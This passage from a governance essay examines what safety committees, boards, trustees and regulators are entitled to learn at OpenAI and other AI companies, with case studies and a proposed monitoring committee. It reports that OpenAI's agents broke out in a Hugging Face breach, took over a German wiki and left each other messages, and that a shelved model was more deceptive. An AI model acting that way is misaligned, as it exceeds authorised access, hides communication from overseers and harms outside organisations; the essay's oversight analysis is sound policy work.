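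Most of these arrangements take effect only when a model is released. The framework requires some safeguards while a dangerous model is still in development, but it doesn't require anyone to tell the committee when a test goes wrong. OpenAI was rewriting the framework but still applying it on 1 September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* classed Astra as the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

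OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which covers the company's legal duties, also requires staff to present material updates to the framework to the committee. Staff must present them to the directors of OpenAI Ireland as well, the subsidiary responsible for OpenAI's models in the European Union. OpenAI does not specify whether the committee and directors see an update before it takes effect. The committee should therefore learn of material changes to the rules on incidents, but the published text does not entitle it to be told when an incident happens.

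### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI's nonprofit is a charity, and state attorneys general supervise charities. In October 2025 Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California agreed not to oppose the company's restructuring in return for commitments. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises Delaware's terms. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a signed agreement, gives more detail.

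| Recipient | What OpenAI owes | When |
|---|---|---|
| Chair of the Safety and Security Committee | A seat as observer at all meetings of the company's board and its committees; all information regularly shared with that board; anything else shared with it on AI safety and security | No separate deadline |
| The committee | An "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security | Under a contract between the company and the Foundation |
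| OpenAI Foundation | Access to the company's research, models and employees, as far as it reasonably needs them for its mission | As needed |
| California's attorney general | Written notice, with all material facts, before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a new mission, weaker rights to appoint directors or a move out of California | At least 21 days ahead |
| California's attorney general | Notice of material changes to the committee's authority | In advance, with no number of days |
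| California's attorney general | Meetings with the company's senior staff and with members of a Foundation board committee | Quarterly for staff, twice a year for board members |
| Delaware's attorney general | Notice of significant changes in corporate governance | In advance, with no number of days |

Kolter's rights as chair depend on what executives choose to put before the company's directors. If executives don't tell the directors about a failed test, they don't have to tell him either. Unlike regular papers, one-off papers must be shared with him only if they relate to safety and security, and somebody at the company has to decide which ones do. A lawyer preparing a paper on a deal with Microsoft, for example, might see the deal as purely commercial even if it let Microsoft test an unreleased model.

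The conditions also required the Foundation to have a second director who does not sit on the company's board, but gave that person no observer seat. For information about the company, Paul Christiano, whom the Foundation has named to such a role, would have to rely on Kolter, colleagues who sit on both boards, and the right of every Delaware director to inspect the corporation's records.

The Foundation's access to employees and models could be more useful. If the Foundation and the company disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could try to use this power to get full-time staff, or a copy of a model to test for itself. Executives might resist, because the clause mentions "services and resources", which sounds more like help with the Foundation's work than a right to investigate the company. The two boards also have mostly the same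 members, so largely the same people would be on both sides of a disagreement.

An approval right should give overseers more information than a power to halt releases, because executives who need consent have to make their case. How much they learn at OpenAI depends on the contract. California's terms describe the right as "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", and outsiders do not know what that practice was. The attorney general should know more, since OpenAI had to give his office the contract promptly.

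Only the attorney general and OpenAI are parties to the memorandum, so only they can take a dispute under it to the Superior Court in San Francisco. If executives withheld board papers from Kolter, he could complain to the attorney general's office but could not sue under the memorandum himself.

The 21-day notice has the best remedy for incomplete disclosure. If the notice leaves out required information, it counts as never filed and the 21 days do not start. Executives who want a quick deal therefore lose time by being vague. The attorney general may also hire experts to examine the transaction, and the Foundation has to pay their reasonable costs. None of this applies to safety tests, where an incomplete briefing to the committee does not automatically stop a release.

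OpenAI also has a Mission Advisory Council. The three researchers dismissed in October 2026 sent their letter to the council, the committee and the Safety Advisory Group. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the recipients "hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". OpenAI does not seem to have published the council's terms or any rule on what executives must tell it. If the council is advisory, as its name suggests, its members are entitled only to the information the company has agreed to give them.

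### Anthropic's trust and board

Anthropic splits oversight between its directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect some of those directors and have no financial stake in the company. In 2023, Anthropic said the trust's special class of shares entitled it to notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. Anthropic did not list the actions or say how much notice the trust would get.

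Such a right suits decisions like mergers, which executives can recognise as major while planning them, but it would probably not cover a worrying test result. The trustees are not directors, so they lack a director's broad right to inspect records and have only a shareholder's narrower one. They could ask the directors they elected for information, but those directors owe their duties to the company and might have to keep some matters confidential.

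Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, has gone further on test results. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model had adequate safeguards. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision with the board and the trust, along with the report behind it, internal feedback and any external feedback.

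This rule combined advance notice with a limited right to documents. The internal feedback matters most because it could show directors that engineers disagreed with the report, which a summary by the chief executive might leave out. But the rule set no minimum time for directors and trustees to read the file, so executives could comply by sending it an hour before a launch.

The same version required the Responsible Scaling Officer to notify the board promptly of any breach of the policy that posed a material risk of catastrophic harm, and to update the board regularly on substantial breaches and overall trends. Staff could report breaches anonymously, and the company had to provide a way to take complaints about the officer to a director. The policy gave the directors and trustees no special remedy if executives ignored these requirements. They would have had to use their ordinary powers,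 which for the board include dismissing the chief executive.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3 centres on Risk Reports, which the company promised to publish every three to six months. The schedule lets trustees notice when a report is late, and publication lets outsiders point out mistakes to the trustees, who have other jobs and may miss them. However, a report written for publication can leave out sensitive details that an overseer would want to see.

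### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind has published more about its internal reviewers than about what directors receive. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework listed bodies that might review the company's plans when a model approached a dangerous level of capability, including the AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg. The members of these councils work for the company, so the councils are closer to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group than to an independent committee. Alphabet's board, which also oversees many other businesses, is above them. Alphabet does not seem to have published a rule on which safety results must reach its directors.

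Meta's 2025 framework for advanced models likewise left decisions on releases to senior people inside the company. Its directors have much stronger rights on privacy. A 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required Meta, then called Facebook, to create an independent privacy committee of its board. An outside assessor reports directly to the committee every quarter. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, must personally certify that the company is complying and could face civil or criminal penalties for a false certification.

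Meta's privacy committee receives a standing briefing with independent verification and a penalty for misstatement. A regulator imposed these requirements after Meta broke an earlier order, so the committee did not have to negotiate for them. Meta has published nothing comparable for the safety of its AI models.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which SpaceX bought in February 2026, has disclosed the least. In a framework of August 2025 it described assigning particular risks to "risk owners" among its staff. It does not seem to have published a schedule for briefing directors or a duty to tell them about incidents. All three companies may have detailed private rules. Their directors also have the usual rights under company law, but an outsider cannot tell what executives must send them without being asked.

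### European and Californian duties

Companies can voluntarily follow the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show they comply with the AI Act. Under the code's safety chapter, a company assigns oversight of "systemic" risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks, to its board or another suitable independent body. It must also give the people responsible for managing these risks adequate resources, including access to information. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

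The code therefore requires someone to be in charge of oversight but lets the company decide which documents that person sees and how often. OpenAI has given the task to the directors of OpenAI Ireland "for EU purposes". They oversee models that colleagues in San Francisco build and test, and may know even less about those tests than the Foundation's committee does. If the arrangement fails, the European Commission can take action against the company under the AI Act, but the code gives the Irish directors no claim of their own.

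Companies must also report serious incidents to the authorities within set times. These deadlines may help directors indirectly, because a company preparing a report to a regulator has good reason to tell its board. But after OpenAI confirmed that its agents had taken over a German wiki site, Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the code had no deadline for that kind of event.

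California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, comes closest to a legal right to a safety briefing. Since 1 January 2026, large AI developers have had to let employees who work on the most serious risks report dangers anonymously within the company. They must share these reports and the company's responses with their officers and directors "at least once each quarter". If an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing in a report, the company does not have to share it with that person.

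For directors, this improves on the briefings that companies have promised because the information starts with employees rather than executives, and directors need not ask for it. However, a quarter is a long time in AI development, and the right covers only what employees choose to report. The danger must also count as a catastrophic risk under the act, broadly one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars of damage from a single incident. An engineer's complaint about a badly monitored test might not qualify.

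The law is also awkward to apply to OpenAI, because the company has made OpenAI OpCo, a limited liability company, responsible for complying with SB 53, and such companies often have no directors. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, which is further up the structure. The most sensible reading is that the quarterly reports should go to the board of the company that builds the models. They would then be information "regularly shared" with that board, which would give Kolter, as an observer, a legal basis for seeing employees' warnings every three months.

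The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the act's rules on published frameworks and incident reports. That penalty does not cover the duty to inform directors, which is in a different part of the law, among the protections for whistleblowers.

### When the committee learned of the summer's incidents

OpenAI first publicly connected the committee to the Hugging Face breach on 24 July 2026, three days after the company disclosed its role. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that outside advisers were helping with a review "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". The committee therefore knew about the breach by then, but the public record does not show when it found out or whether anyone had told it about the earlier warning signs.

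The warning signs went back to late May, about eight weeks before the disclosure. OpenAI staff "missed and failed to act on" several of them, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026). The company's safety and security leaders apparently did not learn promptly of the discovery that agents were leaving each other messages, so executives may have had nothing to pass on to the committee.

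If the committee heard nothing until after the attack, it is hard to find a published rule that OpenAI would have broken. Nobody was releasing the models, so no briefing on a major release was due. The committee could have demanded a report, but it had no known reason to suspect that it needed one. Kolter was entitled to whatever safety information the company's directors received, which may have been nothing. The rules on incidents required staff to notify the "appropriate internal teams", which would not normally include a committee of another organisation's board.

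The outside investigation could have supplied only part of the missing information. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page account of the breach, and METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, published a 91-page analysis. OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune. That week was a reasonable place to start because it included many of the key events, but it left out the warnings of May and June and the server crash of 4 July. An overseer would need to study those to find out why nobody had raised the alarm. There is no public sign of whether the committee helped choose the dates.

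OpenAI had reportedly known about another incident, on the German wiki, for months before independent researchers revealed it. On 16 September the company disclosed six more safety incidents and introduced a new process for reporting such problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). By early October it had alerted more than 100 organisations to unwanted activity by its agents. As with the breach, the public record does not show when the board or the committee learned of these incidents. The new process would help them if it required staff to pass serious reports up to the committee, but if it only sped up reports to managers, the committee would still have to wait for those managers to inform it.

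It is equally unclear what the attorneys general knew. California's quarterly meetings with OpenAI were supposed to provide "timely information about its operations", and there should have been time for at least two between the restructuring and July. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Bonta had issued an investigative subpoena about cybersecurity incidents. Bonta may have wanted more information than the meetings had given him, but investigators often subpoena even cooperative companies because it helps them obtain complete records.

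Representative Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI asking for the logs of the incidents. The reply he received on 31 August referred him to the company's blog post, a conference presentation and the outside analysis. His office called this "insufficient" because the logs were still missing. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had the power to require the logs, but the public record does not show whether it did.

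### Warnings that did reach executives

Months before the breach, two OpenAI employees told top executives in emails that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures in response. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), Marcus, a critic of the company, called for its management to be replaced.

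The public record does not show whether the board or the committee received these emails or an account of them. The emails test the rules better than the messages between agents do, because the executives had read the emails. If the committee was not told about them, the executives knew more than it did about a subject central to its job, and they could have fixed that by forwarding an email.

The executives may have had an innocent reason not to forward the complaint to the committee. Executives at a large company receive many complaints about rushed work, and this one looks much more important now than it would have in the spring. If they had forwarded every warning from staff, the committee's part-time members might have missed this one. But the committee could delay releases, so it had an obvious interest in a complaint about the monitoring of models that the company considered dangerous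 enough to test for hacking, and in the executives' answer, which was about the release schedule.

OpenAI's rules set out no clear way for the warnings to reach the committee. Under the Preparedness Framework, any employee can raise a concern about a breach of the policy, and the company commits to tracking and investigating it. The framework does not require anyone to tell the committee the result.

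If the employees wrote in 2026, SB 53 was already in force and might have given them a route to the board. If they had used the company's anonymous channel, and their concern was serious enough to qualify, directors should have received it within about three months. Emails to executives probably do not count as using that channel, so employees who raise a concern directly with executives can have less chance of reaching the board than those who report it anonymously.

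### Before OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said it had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters also cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to tasks users authorised.

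These accounts do not show what the committee was told before the decision, or whether it asked for the delay. The committee may have seen the test results and objected, or Jain and other executives may have stopped the release before any briefing was due. Kolter testified in May that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, which makes the first possibility plausible, but he was describing earlier models.

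The same gap affects OpenAI's decision in August to pause its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a training stage in which a model learns by trial and error. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described the pause as the company's decision, and the committee's part in it is unknown.

Neither decision is a strong test of the briefings, because an executive who has decided to stop a project has little reason to hide the evidence against it from a safety committee. Briefings matter more when executives want to go ahead despite a poor result, and the committee could then be the only body able to stop them.

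### What the dismissed researchers' letter reveals

The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around the beginning of October evidently had some contact with overseers. Korbak and colleagues wrote in their letter that Mikita Balesni had been working on an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable to humans "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite". At least some directors could therefore hear about a safety problem directly from a researcher. The letter does not name the directors or show that they discussed the summer's incidents, although Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach.

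The researchers also mentioned rumours that they had shared a "board-level memo". They called this a mistaken assumption and said nobody at OpenAI had raised it with them. The contents of any such memo are not public, so it is not evidence of what directors knew.

The researchers emailed their letter, with its warning about frightened staff, to the committee without going through executives, and published it on 8 October. OpenAI disputed their account of the dismissals. A research leader wrote in an internal memo, which the company gave to NPR, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns" (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). The company said the three had mishandled sensitive information, and it told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

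OpenAI's reported replies address the reasons for the dismissals but not what the overseers knew about them. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, and Balesni had worked on it too. The committee was supposed to oversee the company's review of the same breach, so it had good reason to want to know before executives dismissed the two men. No published rule required executives to tell the committee, and the public record does not show whether they did.

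California law gives worried employees a reason to go to the committee rather than to outsiders. According to Nolan, Charlie Bullock, a policy specialist at the research group LawAI, wrote that the law protects employees who report wrongdoing to the government or within their company, but not those who go to private organisations such as METR. A report to the Foundation's committee would probably count as internal, but the Foundation is separate from the company, so a cautious employee might want a lawyer to confirm it. OpenAI could remove that doubt by naming the committee as a place to report concerns.

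The researchers had urged OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside assessors, and on 16 November the company announced that it had begun to do so. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first four. It also includes rules on where they work, how they talk to employees, what they can publish and how to settle disputes. The assessors could tell the committee what executives have missed or left out, provided the committee receives their findings directly and not in a summary by the company's leadership.

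## What each information right would have changed

Most of the newer rules at AI companies assume that better-informed overseers would get better results. The cases at DeepMind Health, Axon and OpenAI offer a way to check. For an information right to have made a difference, four premises have to be true:

1. The overseer lacked a fact when it mattered.
2. The right would have delivered that fact in time.
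3. The overseer would then have acted differently.
4. That action would have changed the outcome.

Each premise depends on the ones before it, so small doubts compound. Someone who is 80% sure of each of the four premises, assuming the earlier ones hold, should be only 41% sure that the right would have helped. "Outcome" here means the company's decision, its timing or its terms. Directors who hear about a launch in advance may trust the chief executive more, but the launch may still go ahead as planned.

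### Four cases and five rights

The table shows how likely each right was to get the missing fact to the overseer in time to use it. It assumes 30 days' advance notice, quarterly briefings and rules that covered the subject. The last column gives the main reason the outcome might have stayed the same anyway.

| Case | Advance notice | Standing briefing | Inspection right | Direct access to staff | Independent verification | Main obstacle to a different outcome |
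|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Health transfer | Uncertain | Uncertain | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Alphabet controlled the decision and had promised the panel nothing |
| Axon announcement | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Uncertain | Unlikely | Smith could reject the board's advice |
| ChatGPT launch | Likely | Uncertain | Unlikely | Uncertain | Unlikely | The directors would probably have let it go ahead |
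| GPT-4 approvals | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely | Uncertain | Likely | The features might have passed review |

Advance notice is most useful for preventing surprises. It does little to correct a wrong statement, because executives can repeat the error in the notice. Inspection lets a director check an answer she has been given, but it doesn't help a director who has no idea that anything is happening.

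### The transfer to Google

Many of DeepMind Health's reviewers apparently did not know that the Streams team was moving to Google, though Huppert remembers it differently. A duty to give the reviewers 30 days' notice would have helped only if DeepMind Health's executives knew of the plan that early and were free to share it. Alphabet might well have told them to keep quiet. To be reliable, the duty would have had to bind Alphabet too.

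A quarterly briefing on the company's future plans is a fairly natural idea. In 2018 DeepMind Health told its Independent Review Panel that patients, the public and NHS staff, when consulted about the company's values, cared less about published contracts than about the "company roadmap and priorities". If Alphabet was already considering the move that summer, a briefing that covered ownership would have required executives to mention it, refuse to answer or say something false. If the idea first came up in October, the briefing could easily have missed it.

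The panel could already read DeepMind Health's files and talk to its staff. More access of this kind would have helped little if only a few people at Alphabet knew of the plan.

With a month's warning, the reviewers could have published an objection and urged the hospitals to insist on a successor panel. The hospitals' contracts with DeepMind gave them some bargaining power. But the reviewers were free to do both after the announcement too, and the transfer took another ten months to complete. Earlier notice would mainly have let them act as a panel, before the company disbanded it. That might have saved some form of outside review, but it probably would not have stopped the move.

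### Thirty days at Axon

A 30-day rule would have given Axon's ethics board the time it lacked. Smith announced the school drones nine days after the shooting in Uvalde. If the shooting prompted his decision, as he said, the rule would have delayed the announcement until at least 23 June.

The members would almost certainly have used the time. According to Friedman and colleagues, it was unclear how a drone would reach the part of a school where the gunman was, and Axon later suggested cutting an opening in every door. With a month for discussion, the members would probably have raised that problem in private. According to their resignation statement, which the Policing Project published, they had also insisted on controls for the police pilot in case Axon went ahead against their advice, so they might have drafted controls for schools too.

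The argument fails mainly at the fourth premise, that acting on the information would have changed the outcome. Smith already knew that most of the board opposed even the narrower pilot, and he went ahead after Friedman begged him to wait. Before the resignations, he told the Associated Press that he was still pressing ahead. He paused the project only after nine members had publicly resigned, and they did not need earlier notice to resign.

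The members' non-disclosure agreements would have made a longer notice period less useful. Members could have resigned during it, but they could not have explained why until Axon announced the drones. Ryan Calo, a law professor and one of the members who resigned, later told The Markup that ethics is good but "law needs to be a backstop".

Notice might still have helped simply by delaying the announcement. Smith acted in the shock after Uvalde, and by late June he might have been less certain, or the former police chiefs who supported the pilot might have persuaded him to start with it. This is speculative. A rule that Axon could announce nothing until the board had published its advice would have been more dependable, but it would have given the board the power to delay the company, which goes beyond a right to information.

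It is unclear whether access to staff would have alerted the board sooner. The employees preparing the announcement must have known about it before the board did, and one board member was already a contact for worried staff. But an employee would have had to speak up, or a board member call the right person, within a few days.

### ChatGPT and the GPT-4 features

OpenAI's directors had the power to stop ChatGPT's launch, and executives could have told them about it a few weeks beforehand, when they told Microsoft. It is less clear that the directors would have acted differently. They had seen the more advanced GPT-4 that summer, and staff expected few people to use the new chatbot. The directors might have asked how OpenAI planned to handle misuse by the public, but they seem unlikely to have blocked what the company called a research preview.

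The lack of notice may have mattered more a year later than it did at the time. McCauley testified that the episode was one of the incidents that led to Altman's dismissal, so a two-line email in November 2022 would have given the directors one less reason to distrust him in November 2023.

A quarterly briefing would have covered ChatGPT only if it had fallen in the short period between the plan and the release. Direct access to staff would have helped only if a director had talked to the right team during those weeks. Inspection and outside verification are even less suited to alerting a board to a planned release.

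Altman reportedly told the directors that the Deployment Safety Board had approved all three GPT-4 features, when it had approved only one. Advance notice of the features or a regular safety briefing would have come from the same executives and could have repeated the error. The argument's second premise, that the directors would have received the fact, therefore fails unless they could see the safety board's own records, as Toner reportedly did.

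The directors already had a legal right to inspect the company's records, so another right to ask would have added little. A rule requiring executives to attach the signed record whenever they reported an approval would have helped more. If executives said three features had been approved but attached a record for only one, a director could ask about the other two without accusing anyone of lying.

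An outside verifier would probably have caught the error too, but would have cost more. Talking to staff could have worked just as well, because anyone on the safety board could have corrected the number in a sentence. But the directors had no obvious reason to call. The simplest arrangement would have been for the safety board to report its decisions to the directors itself.

The later premises look stronger here than in the other cases. Outside directors held a majority of the seats that winter, and if they had learned that two features had not been through review, they could have told OpenAI to wait. That would have delayed the features, provided OpenAI had not already released them, but the reviewers might then have approved both.

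### Leaks and confidentiality

Executives can reasonably object that telling more people makes a leak more likely. Of the two outside panels, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel could talk to the press "however and whenever" it wished, while members of Axon's panel had to keep unreleased products secret.

The agreements at Axon probably help explain why members heard about the armed drone so early and why engineers answered their detailed written questions, while many of DeepMind's reviewers felt blindsided by the transfer of the Streams team. But Axon also wanted advice about the drone, which would have been hard to get without describing it, while Alphabet was not asking the panel whether to move the team.

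The Axon AI Ethics Board could not tell the public about every technology it had reviewed. Because abandoned products stay secret, outsiders may never learn of the cases in which its advice worked best.

A better agreement would let members speak if the company broke its promise to consult them, or once a fixed period had passed. Executives would then take a greater risk whenever they volunteered information, so they might share only what the rules required. An adviser's freedom to speak therefore works best alongside a firm duty to disclose. The conflict is milder for directors, who have a legal duty to keep the company's secrets.

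### Overload, delay and liability

More information can also leave overseers with less time to think, as Axon's board found in its first year. The board got papers in advance and also divided the work. A group that included six of its members discussed face recognition by phone between full meetings, and a later subcommittee researched the drone proposal. A company can also keep each notice short, with one line about each launch and the full test results attached for anyone who wants them.

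An executive could still bury one bad result in 400 pages. A rule requiring failed and unexplained tests to appear on the first page would help, because leaving one out would then be a clear breach.

How serious an objection delay is depends on the length of the notice period and the product's schedule. A month's consultation would have mattered very little to Axon, since its drones were still years away. A software company that decides on Monday to answer a rival's release on Friday would find a 30-day rule intolerable. But it could easily comply with a one-day rule, which would have been enough to keep OpenAI's directors from learning about ChatGPT on Twitter.

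The notice period should depend on what the overseer has to do. A director who only needs to know about a launch can manage with a day's notice, while a part-time committee that has to study safety tests may need two weeks. Urgent security fixes should be exempt from advance notice and reported afterwards, because a rule that left a dangerous fault in place for two weeks would be worse than no rule.

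Some directors may prefer not to receive warnings, for fear that shareholders will sue them over what they were told. The dismissal of the second Boeing lawsuit should reassure them. Directors who read a warning and ask sensible questions about it are in a strong position, unlike those who learn that the company is breaking a safety law and deliberately do nothing. That exception is hardly an argument for keeping directors uninformed.

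Fear of lawsuits could still worsen the information directors receive, because company lawyers may advise executives to deliver bad news by phone or to describe it too vaguely to be called a warning later. Directors can insist on written reports with the test results attached, but they will have to do so repeatedly.

### Meta's answers about cross-check

Executives may also comply selectively, answering what an overseer asks and omitting what it did not think to ask about. Meta's Oversight Board is a good test of this objection because it has stronger rights than Axon's or DeepMind's advisers had. Its rulings on individual posts bind the company, and it can ask Meta questions about each case.

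The Oversight Board (2021) reported that October that Facebook, now Meta, had answered 130 of the board's 156 questions, partly answered 12 and declined 14. Several of the declined questions concerned users' past behaviour, which the company considered irrelevant. Seven of the 14 refusals came from the case on the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts, in which the board asked 46 questions.

The board's inquiries sometimes led Facebook to change its decisions before the board ruled. When the board shortlisted cases and asked Facebook to confirm that they were eligible, the company found that it had decided 38 of them wrongly. It acted on 35. In the other three, the users had already deleted their posts.

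The same report accused the company of not being "fully forthcoming" about cross-check, a programme that gave posts by politicians, celebrities and other prominent users an extra review before removal. When Facebook referred Trump's suspension to the board, it asked for guidance on political leaders' accounts but did not mention cross-check. The board learned of the programme's role only because it asked whether Trump's page had gone through the ordinary process.

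Facebook also said that cross-check applied to a "small number of decisions". In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published an account based on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had taken. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights* reports that her disclosures showed the programme included millions of accounts and had allowed billions of views of posts that Facebook would otherwise have removed. The company then admitted that its wording could mislead. It had meant that the number was small compared with the millions of decisions its teams make a day.

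The failure to mention cross-check was an omission, and "a small number" was a half-truth that an actual figure would have corrected. The board's 83% rate of full answers reflects neither problem, because it covers only the questions the board knew to ask.

After the leak, Facebook agreed to give the board the cross-check documents that the newspaper had reported on, and to volunteer wider context that might be relevant to the board's cases. The first commitment amounted to a one-off right to inspect papers that journalists had already seen. The promise to volunteer context was broader, but the company would still decide what was relevant. The board said it would report on whether the company kept that promise, and it sought out former employees who had come forward.

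Meta asked the Oversight Board to review its cross-check programme in *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021). The board published *Meta's cross-check program* in December 2022, 14 months after accepting the request. By then it had learned that Meta took more than five days on average to decide on posts by users in the programme, so harmful posts stayed up while they were getting most of their views. In March 2023 Meta agreed to adopt 26 of the board's 32 recommendations fully or in part, but it refused to publicly identify the politicians and businesses that the programme protected.

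Meta did not have to follow those recommendations, because only the board's rulings on posts are binding. Its response is therefore evidence that advice can achieve something without a veto, though public pressure after the leak probably did much to make Meta listen. The board had used its right to ask questions to learn that cross-check existed and affected Trump's account, but it learned how big the programme was only after an employee leaked a large file of documents. That is a good reason to give overseers access to staff and records as well as answers.

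### Committees that know more than the company

In many clinical trials, the overseers see results that the sponsor, the company paying for the trial, does not. The sponsor randomly assigns patients to receive the new drug or to receive a placebo or an existing treatment. Patients, doctors and the sponsor usually do not know who is getting which, because knowing could influence how they run the trial or judge its results.

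Someone still has to notice if the drug is killing people, so a data monitoring committee of outside experts reviews the results during the trial. A statistician independent of the trial team normally holds the list of who received which treatment and compares the groups for the committee. According to Morgan Lewis' *FDA Releases Guidance on Data Monitoring Committees for Clinical Trial Management* (2024), the members examine evidence on safety and effectiveness independently of the people running the trial, and advise the sponsor.

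They need to see both because a side effect that would be unacceptable in a useless drug may be tolerable in one that saves lives. King & Spalding, a law firm, describes this as a major change in thinking at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator. The FDA set out its current views in *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), which was still a draft in July 2026.

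The committee meets in two parts. The sponsor can attend the open session, which covers matters such as recruitment and data quality. Only the committee and its statistician normally attend the closed session, where they compare the treatment groups. The draft calls for separate minutes of the two sessions, according to Hogan Lovells' *How to use a data monitoring committee in clinical trials*. Clinical Leader (2024) reported that even the steering committee guiding a trial should never see outcomes by treatment group. After the meeting, the monitoring committee recommends that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial.

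Checking a trial's results early raises the risk of a false positive. If a committee checks five times, at the usual 5% standard each time, it has about a 14% chance of seeing an apparent effect at least once when the drug does nothing. Trial designers therefore set stricter thresholds for the early checks before the trial begins. Setting them in advance also makes it harder for anyone to move them after seeing the results.

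American rules require a data monitoring committee only for some emergency research on patients who cannot give consent, according to Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024). Sponsors have their own reasons to accept one in other trials. The FDA Law Blog notes that a committee may allow a sponsor to continue a trial that it might otherwise have had to end. Suppose several patients die, and the sponsor cannot tell which treatment they were receiving. The sponsor may have to stop the trial, but a committee that can see the treatment assignments may find the deaths evenly divided between the groups and recommend continuing.

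### A monitoring committee for AI models

AI companies could copy much of this arrangement now. The safety committee could agree on a failing score before a model's safety tests begin, and the people who run the tests could send the results to the committee and to executives at the same time. The committee could then discuss the results in a closed session and keep its own minutes. Under a similar arrangement at OpenAI, the directors would have heard about the GPT-4 approvals from the Deployment Safety Board rather than from Altman.

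Hiding the results from the company would be much harder. A drug normally stays the same during a trial, so the sponsor can wait for the results, but developers keep changing a model in response to its tests. They also have the model and can run any test they like. Some of the most important findings, such as the messages that OpenAI's agents left each other, are ones that nobody planned to look for, and engineers cannot investigate such behaviour if they are not allowed to see it.

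A sealed final test is more realistic. Tarn, the imaginary maker of the homework tutor, could pay an outside laboratory to write 2,000 conversations that its engineers had never seen. The laboratory would test the finished tutor on them and give the score to the committee. Executives would learn the score only after the committee had recorded its recommendation, so they could not talk the members into a more lenient standard.

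If the tutor failed, the engineers would need to see the conversations to fix it, and the laboratory would have to write new ones for the next attempt. That would be expensive, so a company would probably reserve sealed tests for its most dangerous models. OpenAI's outside assessors might be able to run them if their agreements allowed them to report to the Safety and Security Committee first.

Trial committees only advise, as Axon's board did, but sponsors have more reason to listen than Smith did. The FDA can request a committee's records once the trial is over, so a sponsor that ignored a warning might have to explain itself to the agency deciding whether to approve the drug. Smith had no such agency to answer to when he rejected his board's advice. A regulator with the right to read an AI safety committee's closed minutes could put similar pressure on executives. California's attorney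 general already has the right to meet members of an OpenAI Foundation board committee twice a year, and could start by asking for that committee's closed minutes.
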